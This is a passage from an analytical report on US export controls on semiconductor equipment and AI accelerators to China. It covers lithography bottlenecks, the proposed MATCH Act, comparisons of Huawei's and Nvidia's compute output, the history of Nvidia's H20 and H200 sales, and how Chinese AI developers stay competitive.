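Beijing guarantees local toolmakers customers by telling companies that want to build or expand a factory to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers, according to the same Reuters report. The government has not published the rule, and officials relax it for advanced lines where no local machine is good enough. A new factory that spends a quarter of its equipment budget on lithography and imports all of it would have to buy two-thirds of its other equipment locally to reach 50%. The rule therefore helps Naura and AMEC most, and does much less for a lithography company without a competitive machine.

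### Why lithography lags

A lithography machine combines several technologies, each hard to copy. The light source of a DUV machine is a laser that must keep its wavelength and energy almost constant, because the lens bends different wavelengths by different amounts. Cymer, an American company that ASML owns, and Japan's Gigaphoton make nearly all of these lasers. The German company Zeiss makes the lenses for ASML's machines. The lenses must be accurate to around a nanometre, and they change shape slightly as the laser warms them.

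The stage that carries the wafer has to be fast and precise. A machine from ASML's NXT:1980 series can process about 275 wafers an hour with 96 exposures on each, or roughly seven a second. For each exposure, the stage accelerates the wafer, moves it in step with the mask and keeps the water film under the lens free of bubbles.

Small disturbances can spoil the alignment. Silicon expands by about 2.6 parts per million for each degree, so warming a 300 mm wafer by a hundredth of a degree makes it about 8 nm wider. That moves a pattern at the edge by about 4 nm. An advanced ASML machine keeps its total alignment error to about 1.5 nm by measuring marks on each wafer and correcting for the distortion before it prints.

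Good corrections require data from years of production. ASML can use data on how lenses, pumps and stages behave across hundreds of machines to improve its next model. A newcomer needs time in working factories to collect such data, but a factory loses money if it lets an unproven machine print its wafers. An anonymous engineer who reports 30 years in the field, @lithos_graphein (2026), writes in *Lithography War* that advanced factories still don't buy Nikon's immersion machines, for example, even though the engineer considers them as good as ASML's.

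Chinese toolmakers have one advantage over Nikon. Their customers may lose access to ASML, and the state can press a factory to accept a worse machine for a few years. Engineers could then collect the data, though they would ruin some wafers.

### Chinese immersion machines and the EUV prototype

SMEE, the Shanghai company whose dry machines already work on mature lines, has spent years developing an immersion model. The best publicly listed Chinese specifications are for a domestic 193 nm machine that China's industry ministry promoted in September 2024, with a resolution of 65 nm and an alignment error of up to 8 nm. SMIC's N+3 process has wires 32.5 nm apart, so a cut between them can be off by only about 8 nm. An 8 nm alignment error would use up that whole margin, leaving no room for any other error.

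Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up with links to SiCarrier, is making a second attempt. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing the start-up's immersion machine, designed for 28 nm chips. With multipatterning, such a machine could in principle print 7 nm-class chips. A trial can show that the machine exposes wafers, but for volume production it must also run day and night and stay aligned for months.

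Forecasts for competitive Chinese machines differ by several years. The Global Times article *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the analyst Xiang Ligang, who expects domestic lithography to become gradually more competitive between 2028 and 2030. Epoch AI expects advanced Chinese machines only after 2030. @lithos_graphein rejects forecasts that China will make the restricted immersion machines by 2030.

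China's EUV project is at an earlier stage. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype early that year. The prototype filled most of a factory floor and generated EUV light, but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. Huawei coordinates the companies and institutes involved.

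EUV machines also need mirrors to direct the light, because glass lenses would absorb it. Even a very good mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, so less than 3% (0.7¹⁰) is left after ten mirrors. If each mirror reflected 60%, only 0.6% would remain, and every exposure would take almost five times as long. Reuters' sources described precision optics as one of the project's main difficulties.

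ASML had a working EUV prototype in 2001, but the first commercial chips made with it came almost two decades later. Chinese engineers know that the method works and can study ASML's solutions, so they should need less time. Even at twice ASML's pace, a prototype from early 2025 would lead to commercial chips only around 2034. Making one working chip by 2028 or 2030 would be a much smaller achievement than supplying a factory with reliable machines.

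### What an installed machine needs

@lithos_graphein estimates that China already has 350 immersion machines, worth more than $25 billion. The Dutch government has blocked exports of newer models to China. Asia Times reports that the government had revoked licences for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i by January 2024. It also reports that the older NXT:1980 series can make 7 to 10 nm chips with multipatterning.

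An immersion machine needs new parts throughout its life. Its laser can fire 6,000 times a second, or about 95 billion times a year if it fires half the time, which wears out the laser's gas chamber and optics. Engineers also replace pumps, filters, sensors and seals. They realign the lens and stage after repairs, and update the software that controls the machine and calculates its corrections.

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes servicing as constant. ASML and Tokyo Electron station full-time employees at customers' factories to maintain and calibrate machines and replace parts. Delays in servicing are expensive because a machine available 80% of the time instead of 95% exposes about 16% fewer wafers a year.

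Unlike a ban on sales, a ban on servicing also affects the machines that print Huawei's chips today. ChinaTalk cites experts who think all the affected machines could stop working within a year. FDD Action (2026), an American advocacy group that supports the bill, thinks Huawei's fleet could become obsolete within a few years.

The damage would probably be gradual. A machine's alignment would drift until it was too poor for N+3's tightest wires, though the machine would still work. SMIC could move it to layers with wires 80 nm apart, where a cut can be off by up to 20 nm, and strip other machines for parts. SMIC would then have fewer machines for 7 nm-class chips, and more of the chips they printed would fail.

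Earlier withdrawals of engineers had mixed results. When American suppliers pulled theirs out of the memory maker JHICC in 2018, it had to halt preparations for mass production at its new factory. YMTC kept its established lines running after American engineers left in October 2022. But ASML's non-American employees could still work in China then, so YMTC's experience doesn't show that a factory can manage without them.

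### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would restrict both sales and servicing. Members of both parties introduced it in April 2026. The original text of the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) sets out this procedure:

1. Within 60 days of enactment, the Commerce and State Departments list the equipment that China can't produce in sufficient quantity and quality. The list must include every immersion DUV machine.
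2. American diplomats immediately begin to press allied countries to ban the same sales and to refuse licences for servicing at listed Chinese facilities.
3. Within 150 days, the Commerce Department issues American rules. For each supplier country, the two departments certify either that it has matched them or that diplomacy has failed. They can postpone this certification once, by at most 90 days.
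4. If diplomacy has failed, the Commerce Department applies US law to the country's machines and denies licences for servicing them.

The bill would give Washington authority over any foreign machine that contains American parts, however few. ASML's DUV machines contain Cymer lasers and other American parts. The bill also defines servicing broadly, to include remote diagnosis, software updates, training and maintenance advice.

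Some of the bill's provisions would affect Huawei in areas other than lithography. The minimum list includes machines that etch and fill the holes for copper columns in high-bandwidth memory. These include Tokyo Electron's etchers, which Epoch AI lists as uncontrolled. The bill would also restrict supplies to every Chinese maker of chipmaking machines, which could cut companies like Naura off from foreign components.

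The restrictions would also be harder to avoid than rules based on ownership, because they cover all facilities of Huawei, SMIC, CXMT, YMTC and Hua Hong, and those of companies that have joint development or technology-transfer agreements with them. A factory owned by the city of Shenzhen could therefore be covered if it develops processes with Huawei. The countrywide ban exempts foreign companies' existing factories in China.

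Freifeld reported for Reuters on 16 April that lawmakers had weakened the bill but kept the countrywide restriction on immersion machines. According to Tom's Hardware, the revision made concessions on cryogenic etching, which cuts very deep holes at low temperature, and softened rules for equipment already installed in the listed facilities. It kept the 150-day deadline.

Supporters then attached the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress aims to pass before year's end. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a July news report on the website of Senator Banks' office, said the Senate's package of amendments would include it. @lithos_graphein wrote in November that the Senate version would end servicing as well as sales.

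On 8 December, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, still thought the act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). That same day, a senior House Republican released a defence bill that included it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said this version was softer but would still stop exports of several critical machines that China can now buy (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). Early reports did not make clear whether the bill kept the servicing limits.

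On 9 December the bill was still awaiting a House vote, which could come that week. It also needed the Senate's approval and the president's signature. If it became law on 31 December with the original timetable, allies would have until 30 May 2027, or 28 August if Washington used the full extension. Chinese factories could use those months to stock up on spare parts, much as Chinese buyers stocked up on Korean memory in late 2024. New machines would be harder to stockpile because ASML can build only a limited number.

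### The dispute over the act

The bill's supporters think foreign machines give Washington power over China's chip output only until China can make its own machines. House Foreign Affairs chairman Brian Mast said in April that China could not make its own chips without foreign machines and probably wouldn't be able to "for years to come". If he is right, a ban could hold back several generations of Ascend chips.

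Sponsors also want to end what they regard as unfair treatment of American companies. The Office of Senator Pete Ricketts (2026) complains that allies supply critical tools and servicing that American firms may not sell. A Chinese factory that loses an American supplier can buy from a Japanese or Dutch one instead, so the American company loses revenue and China loses little.

ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said in October that the act would instead speed up China's work on competing machines, Zhang reports. ASML has an interest in this argument, since it expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China. The research firm Morningstar estimated that the act threatened €5 billion to €7 billion of ASML's sales, but said the company could redirect most of the demand to other customers, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban*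 (2026).

Beijing already pays for domestic lithography and would keep doing so without the act, so the threat of a ban may add little to its motivation. Dassen's argument is stronger when applied to customers. As long as SMIC can buy ASML's older immersion machines, it has little reason to put a worse Chinese one on an important production line. A ban would remove that choice and give Chinese toolmakers the production experience they lack.

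The Dutch government objects mainly to Washington deciding what a Dutch company may export. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the act "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary under existing agreements, ABC News reports. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma travelled to Washington on 9 December to lobby against it. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026) reports that the Netherlands is working with Germany, France and the European Commission, and that it would ask Washington not to apply the restrictions if they became law.

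Such a request might succeed. Sebastian Reyn, ASML's head of geopolitical affairs, told Dutch members of parliament that it was uncertain whether the Trump administration would implement the act even if it passed, according to Nieuws.nl's *ASML en de Match Act* (2026). According to Tom's Hardware, the act's biggest change is that it moves this decision from the executive to Congress. But under the Senate text, officials would still judge whether Dutch policies had "the same practical effect" as American ones, which leaves room for a compromise.

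*U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), an article in the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, accuses Washington of using domestic law to dictate other countries' policies. It says China has repeatedly expressed strong opposition, and points to rules China's State Council issued in April that allow countermeasures against foreign laws China considers unlawful.

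@lithos_graphein opposes the act for a different reason. The engineer shares the goal of limiting China's advanced chips but thinks the act would give China the knowledge it needs to build its own machines. While ASML services the 350 machines, it controls their parts and sees operating data that even the factories can't. If ASML left, a local toolmaker such as Shanghai Aishengna could take over the servicing, take machines apart and collect the data. The engineer thinks this transfer of knowledge would be irreversible and sees no reason to hurry, since chips from today's machines will become obsolete anyway.

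China can already get some of that knowledge. Chinese factories have had these machines for years, and Huawei has bought chipmaking equipment for its engineers to copy. A toolmaker needs only one machine to study its parts, but a factory that hands one over now risks losing ASML's support for its other machines.

Operating data from hundreds of machines would be the larger gain, but China could collect it only while the machines ran. If they failed within a year, as some experts expect, Chinese engineers would have little time to learn from them. The act could backfire most badly if local engineers kept the machines running for many years, because China would gain the data and SMIC would keep much of its output. Continued foreign servicing would avoid this, but it would also keep SMIC's advanced lines running.

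## Have the restrictions slowed competitive accelerators?

The restrictions have almost certainly made Huawei's accelerators slower and scarcer, because TSMC could otherwise still make the logic dies and South Korean companies could supply the memory. The size of the effect is much harder to estimate. The restrictions have also given Chinese suppliers orders that foreign companies would probably have won. So far they have held back China's AI models less than its chips, partly because Chinese developers still train largely on American hardware.

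### Four measures and their comparison cases

Every estimate of the controls' effect depends on an assumption about what would have happened without them, and the appropriate assumption differs for each measure.

| Measure | Position in 2026 | Comparison case |
|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | The Ascend 950 has about half the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's H100 from 2022 | An Ascend made on TSMC's newest processes, with South Korean memory |
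| Number of chips | About 1.5 million Ascends and 5.9 million Nvidia chips | The number Huawei could sell if it could buy wafers and memory freely |
| Total compute | 0.88 million H100-equivalents from Huawei and 23 million from Nvidia | Chinese chips made without controls, plus all the foreign chips that Chinese companies would import |
| Quality of AI models | The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones | The same developers with as much compute as they could afford |

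Huawei's first Ascend 910, which TSMC made in 2019, had a peak of 256 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about twice that of Nvidia's V100. Nvidia regained the lead with the A100 a year later, but the two companies' chips were still close in rated speed. Huawei has since fallen about four years behind in speed per chip.

The controls probably don't explain the whole gap. AMD and Intel could both use TSMC throughout this period, and both still sell far fewer AI chips than Nvidia. Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the Ascend 950 in 4-bit calculations. The B300 has about twice as much logic silicon, on a TSMC process about 1.2 times as dense as SMIC's N+3, which together account for a factor of about 2.4. The remaining factor of 2.8 comes from differences such as circuit design, clock speed and power, which the controls affect less directly.

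### Huawei's output and Nvidia's

Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's, which is 1.979 PFLOPS. It uses 16-bit speeds for the Ascend 910C, which doesn't support 8-bit numbers. An Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100 and a 910C as about 0.8. In the estimate for 2026, 1.07 million Ascend 950s provide about 540,000 H100-equivalents, and 430,000 older 910Cs provide the other 340,000.

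Nvidia's 5.9 million chips each have the compute of almost four H100s. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, each with roughly a seventh of the compute, so its total compute is less than 4% of Nvidia's. At the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the share reaches 6%.

Epoch AI measures Huawei's lag by finding when Nvidia first sold a chip of similar speed. The Ascend 950 does not match the H100, which began shipping four years earlier. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to be the first Ascend to come close to Nvidia's B200, from late 2024. It concludes that Huawei will stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

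For total compute after 2026, Epoch AI calculates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. In 2026 that means 240,000 Ascend 950DTs, or about 0.5% of Nvidia's compute. In 2028 it means just under 1 million H100-equivalents, or about 1%. The overall gap is the product of two smaller ones:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei with Chinese HBM alone | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
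| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | About 200 times | About 100 times |

More Chinese memory would thus remove much of the first gap, while Nvidia's faster chips would widen the second. Epoch AI also estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11% of Nvidia's compute.

### How well the comparison holds up

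The 1% figure leaves out the Ascend 950PR, which probably doesn't need HBM. Including it would raise Huawei's 2026 output using Chinese memory to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.2% of Nvidia's, though the 950PR is mainly useful for processing prompts.

CXMT's yields are a large uncertainty in the forecast for 2028. If they approached SK Hynix's, Huawei would have enough Chinese HBM for about 2.25 million 960DT-class chips. Each is equivalent to about one H100, so Huawei's share would rise to a little over 2%. In Epoch AI's most optimistic case for 2030, China devotes 18 times as many wafers to HBM as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

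The comparison also uses peak speeds. Epoch AI thinks the real gap is wider because Nvidia's software keeps its chips busier. Published training results don't always fit that view. The B300's peak speed is 2.8 times the 910C's, but the Beam developers got only about 1.7 times as much useful work from each B300 as the Shenzhen institute that post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro got from each 910C. The two teams trained different models in different ways, so the results show only that peak speeds can understate or overstate the real gap.

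Memory bandwidth is a better guide than arithmetic speed to how fast chips generate answers. Measured by bandwidth, Huawei's output with Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Huawei does better on this measure because memory bandwidth has improved more slowly across the industry than arithmetic speed has.

Comparing Huawei with Nvidia also leaves out other chip designers in both countries. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei provides about 80% of China's domestic AI compute, which would put the Chinese total for 2026 at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or nearly 5% of Nvidia's output. Google, Amazon and AMD also design accelerators, and including them in the US total would widen the gap again.

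### What later news changes

Huawei's new roadmap makes the lag in chip speed look shorter, at least for 4-bit numbers. Epoch AI projected that Nvidia's lead would grow to 17.5 times in 2027, with Rubin at 35 PFLOPS and the Ascend 950 still at 2. Huawei now plans to have the 4-PFLOPS 960DT ready early that year and the 8-PFLOPS 960PR ready in the third quarter. If it keeps to that schedule, Nvidia's lead would fall to about 4.4 times. The 960PR would also arrive less than three years after the B200, and more than a year before the 970 was due to reach the same 4-bit speed. Its 8-bit speed is only 2 PFLOPS, though, so the lag remains longer for work that needs more precision.

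Huawei will probably make fewer Ascend 950DTs this year than Epoch AI estimated, because CXMT's HBM3E is arriving late. If it made none, its total would fall from 880,000 to about 720,000 H100-equivalents.

Smuggling may also have added less than Epoch AI estimated. Epoch AI inferred the volume from two distributors' revenue, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte. A Shenzhen broker has since quoted $4,000 for HBM3E. If that buys one 24 GB stack, the price is about $167 per gigabyte, and the same revenue would represent far less memory.

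At an assumed price of $20,000, the 950DT gave as much memory bandwidth per dollar as a $40,000 B300, and the B300 gave 3.4 times as much 4-bit speed per dollar. At Huawei's current asking price of about $37,000, the 950DT gives about half as much bandwidth per dollar as the B300, and the B300 gives about 6 times as much 4-bit speed per dollar. Chinese companies pay this much because they can't legally import the B300.

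### The case that the controls worked

Huawei's current difficulties stem from specific restrictions. The lack of EUV machines lowers SMIC's yields and probably led Huawei to shrink its AI dies, while the shortage of HBM led to a version of the 950 with slower memory. The first Ascend on a 5 nm-class process will probably not arrive before 2028. Epoch AI concludes that the controls made Huawei's progress "far harder, slower, and more expensive" but did not stop it.

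To estimate the effect of scarce memory, Patel and colleagues calculated how many Ascends Huawei could make if it had enough HBM for every logic die. In 2026 it could make more than 5 million 910Cs instead of about 300,000. Those 5 million would equal about 4 million H100s, or 17% of Nvidia's output.

That number is better read as an upper limit. Making five million 910Cs a year takes 10 million working dies. If only 16 of the 80 dies on each wafer worked, as CSIS's sources reported in early 2025, SMIC would need 52,000 wafers a month, almost all of its estimated advanced capacity. If half the dies worked, it would need 21,000.

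The chips would also need 40 million HBM stacks. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips use about 47 million, at eight each, and Epoch AI puts Nvidia's share of world HBM output at 52%. That implies a world output of around 90 million stacks, so Huawei would have had to buy over 40% of it in competition with Nvidia. Without the controls, Huawei could have bid for those stacks, but it could hardly have bought them all.

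The calculation removes only the limit on memory. Without any controls, Huawei would have ordered its dies from TSMC, which had much better yields and newer processes. Its chips could then have been far faster, and SMIC's capacity would have mattered much less.

Chinese developers say they are short of compute. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the ban on advanced chips was a problem for his company and that money had never been one. MiniMax's founder has made a similar complaint. Such complaints can help developers win state support or excuse a weak model, but Huawei's price increases also suggest a shortage. Patel and colleagues argue that DeepSeek would already have released R2 and V4 by September 2025 if Huawei had made more chips. That is doubtful for R2, because DeepSeek reportedly struggled to complete any training run on Ascend chips.

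### The case that they backfired

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that banning chip sales to China pushes the country to build up its own industry. In written remarks to Congress in December 2026, he said that keeping Nvidia out gives Huawei an opening to develop chips that can compete with Nvidia's, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He also argues that sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Nvidia has a large financial interest in these sales. Huang valued China's AI market at $50 billion in 2025.

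The controls have helped Huawei find customers. Chinese companies that would probably prefer Nvidia's chips now wait for Ascends, and their engineers improve Huawei's software while using the chips. But Huawei already sells everything it can make, so extra demand mostly raises its prices. The 60% price increase for the 950DT adds about $14,000 per card, or $1.4 billion for every 100,000 cards. Huawei can spend that money on better chips and pay its suppliers more, so the controls could help Huawei more once memory and wafers are less scarce.

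Chinese toolmakers have gained too. Some of their recent growth would have happened anyway, because Beijing set its goal of a domestic chip industry in 2014, five years before the Huawei listing. The controls mainly changed the attitude of private companies, which previously had little commercial reason to buy worse Chinese machines.

For a time, the controls also increased some foreign toolmakers' sales. Patel and colleagues found that Japan and the Netherlands often matched American rules six months late or not at all, which gave Chinese factories time to order years' worth of machines. Many important suppliers were earning well over 40% of their revenue in China. American toolmakers lost sales to companies in allied countries, and China still got much of the equipment.

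The lost revenue matters because American companies could have spent it on research. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies forecasts the November 2026 rule on remote access will cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's acting chief executive, expected unfilled orders for newer chips to make up for this. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can replace most of its lost sales in China with sales elsewhere, but it would lose more revenue if demand elsewhere weakened.

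The restrictions can hold back Huawei's accelerators while strengthening China's chip supply chain. With free access to TSMC, Huawei would have had better Ascend chips, but SMIC, CXMT and the toolmakers would have had fewer orders and less help from Huawei. Someone who cares most about how much compute China has in 2026 can reasonably call the controls a success, even if they leave China with a stronger chip industry in 2035.

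### What statistical studies can identify

Economists can measure the effects on American companies more reliably than those on Huawei. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report by Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva, examines American companies whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. It compares them with similar companies that had no such customers, before and after the controls. If the two groups would otherwise have developed in the same way, the difference in how they developed is the effect of the controls.

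The affected suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including those the controls did not target. The study found no evidence that the suppliers replaced them with customers in the United States or friendly countries. The suppliers lost about $130 billion in total market value, and their bank borrowing, profitability and employment fell.

This is good evidence that controls impose costs on American suppliers and that companies cut more ties than the law requires. It provides little evidence about accelerators, because losing a supplier hurts a Chinese customer only if the customer can't find another, and the study doesn't measure the speed or number of the chips that Chinese companies went on to make. The fall in share prices also reflects what investors expected at the time, which may differ from the eventual losses.

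A similar study of Chinese accelerators would be hard. The 2022 controls covered the whole country at once, so there are no unaffected Chinese chip designers to compare with the rest. Huawei, the largest designer, had been under its own restrictions since 2019. Washington also chose to restrict the technologies in which China was weakest. If China now progresses more slowly in lithography than in etching, the controls may be the cause, or lithography may be harder.

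Comparing parts of Huawei's business offers weaker evidence. Epoch AI considers the company most competitive in networks and large systems, where it can do a lot with its own engineering. It lags most in logic and memory, which depend on restricted factories and machines. We would expect this pattern if the controls were holding Huawei back. But Huawei was a world leader in telecoms networks long before 2019 and has never manufactured leading-edge chips itself, so part of the pattern predates the controls.

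### Controls on machines and on finished chips

A ban on finished chips reduces China's compute almost immediately, and Washington can reverse it almost as quickly. A ban on chipmaking machines takes longer to have an effect because factories can keep using the machines they already own, but it limits how many chips China can make years later, whatever Chinese buyers are willing to pay.

The two kinds of control can strengthen each other. If Washington banned only finished chips and let SMIC and CXMT buy any machine, Chinese demand would pay for a rapid expansion of local production. Huang's warning would apply best in that situation. Because machines and memory are also controlled, Huawei can't quickly turn the extra demand into more chips.

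Selling China finished chips while restricting chipmaking machines would add to China's compute, because Huawei would still sell its own limited output, at least while total demand exceeded supply. The sales might still slow the development of Huawei's software, since developers who could get Nvidia chips would have less reason to adapt their models to Ascend. A government that wants to limit China's compute now therefore has good reason to ban both chips and machines, but one that cares more about keeping Chinese developers on American software has a reason to allow some chips.

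American politicians agree more about restricting sales of chipmaking equipment than about restricting sales of chips. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who serves in the administration that approved sales of the H200 chip, told senators in June 2026 that equipment controls were crucial to keeping America's lead, ABC News reports.

The controls on chipmaking machines are weaker in practice than the EUV controls suggest. China already has hundreds of immersion machines, ASML could still ship older models to some SMIC factories in 2025, and SMIC's advanced capacity has grown since. The controls have been far more effective at keeping SMIC on the 7 nm class than at limiting how many 7 nm-class wafers it can process.

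### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below the American limits of October 2023, which depend mainly on arithmetic speed. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's 8-bit speed, but its memory bandwidth is higher, at 4 TB/s against the H100's 3.35 TB/s. A Chinese company could therefore legally buy a chip that was poor at training but very good at generating answers. Huawei promises the same 4 TB/s for its 950DT.

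| Date | Washington's decision | What happened in China |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Sales stopped; Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion |
| July and August 2025 | Licences for the H20, in return for 15% of the revenue | Regulators raised security concerns and discouraged purchases |
| December 2025 | Trump's announcement that approved customers could buy the H200 | No immediate deliveries |
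| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of H200 exports | Beijing withheld import approval for months |
| August 2026 | No change | First deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent |
| November 2026 | New limits on remote access | Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 |

Diplomacy affected the decision on the H20 as much as any judgement about the chip. China had cut off exports of rare-earth minerals and magnets, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Washington had to allow Nvidia's sales so that those exports would resume, according to Patel and colleagues.

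The H200 was a much bigger concession. It has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, with more and faster memory. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but required the chips to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan so that it could collect a 25% tariff (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). If all ten had bought that many, China would have gained a million H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026.

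Beijing blocked most imports of Nvidia's H200 chips. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The following month, Chinese authorities began to approve imports case by case but kept most of each company's allowance outside the mainland. Much of it had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run so many chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. At the end of August, Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*).

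About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $20,000 to $30,000 per chip, that would pay for 80,000 to 120,000 chips, far fewer than the reported 600,000. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the stored chips as sales, or the report may overstate their number.

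If the number is right, Beijing was keeping out chips equal to about two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year. American rules therefore can't explain all of China's shortage of compute in 2026. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher quoted by Technopolis News, thinks Beijing would rather create demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. The two governments' policies are still connected, because a country that had never lost access to foreign chips would have less reason to refuse them.

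On 17 November Kress announced that Nvidia was no longer shipping these products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the decision was permanent. She had taken over when Huang resigned amid scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over the diversion of Nvidia chips to China. At President Trump's request, Nvidia reinstated Huang eleven days after announcing his resignation. As of early December, there was no public sign that H200 shipments had resumed.

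On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules. Senators of both parties questioned him about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Beijing, meanwhile, was holding off on retaliating over the November rule while it waited to see how strictly Washington would enforce it (The Straits Times, 2026, *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*).

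### How Chinese models stay close

A large gap in compute would normally delay a developer by years. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by two-thirds each year. A developer with 1/25 of its rival's compute would then reach each level almost three years later. Chinese models are only months behind, so their developers must have more compute than Huawei's output suggests, or get more from it than this simple calculation allows.

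Efficiency is part of the explanation. Mixture-of-experts designs save computation, and Chinese developers learn from one another because they publish many of their methods. Matching a known result also takes fewer failed experiments than reaching it first. A developer that concentrates its chips on one training run can produce a strong model even if its total compute is small. The shortage will limit it more when it has to test many ideas at once or serve millions of users.

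Distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one, also saves compute. The stronger model's developer has already run the expensive experiments, and the model's answers are better training examples than ordinary text. American AI companies have accused Chinese rivals of distilling their models on a large scale, in violation of the American companies' terms of use. But a developer that relies on distillation needs someone else to build a stronger model first.

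Chinese companies have also used American chips outside China. Megaspeed, for example, sold them computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, though it doesn't describe the evidence. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, told the site that this training may have happened abroad. If so, the quality of these models is poor evidence that Huawei's accelerators are competitive and doesn't show that controls on chipmaking machines have failed.

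The November rule will test how much this access matters. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule would stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around the limits on shipping chips. The rule counts linked data centres together, so operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between them. Operators already providing large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, Morrison Foerster notes. That period runs until 17 February 2027, so models released in 2026 can't show how Chinese developers would fare without rented American chips.
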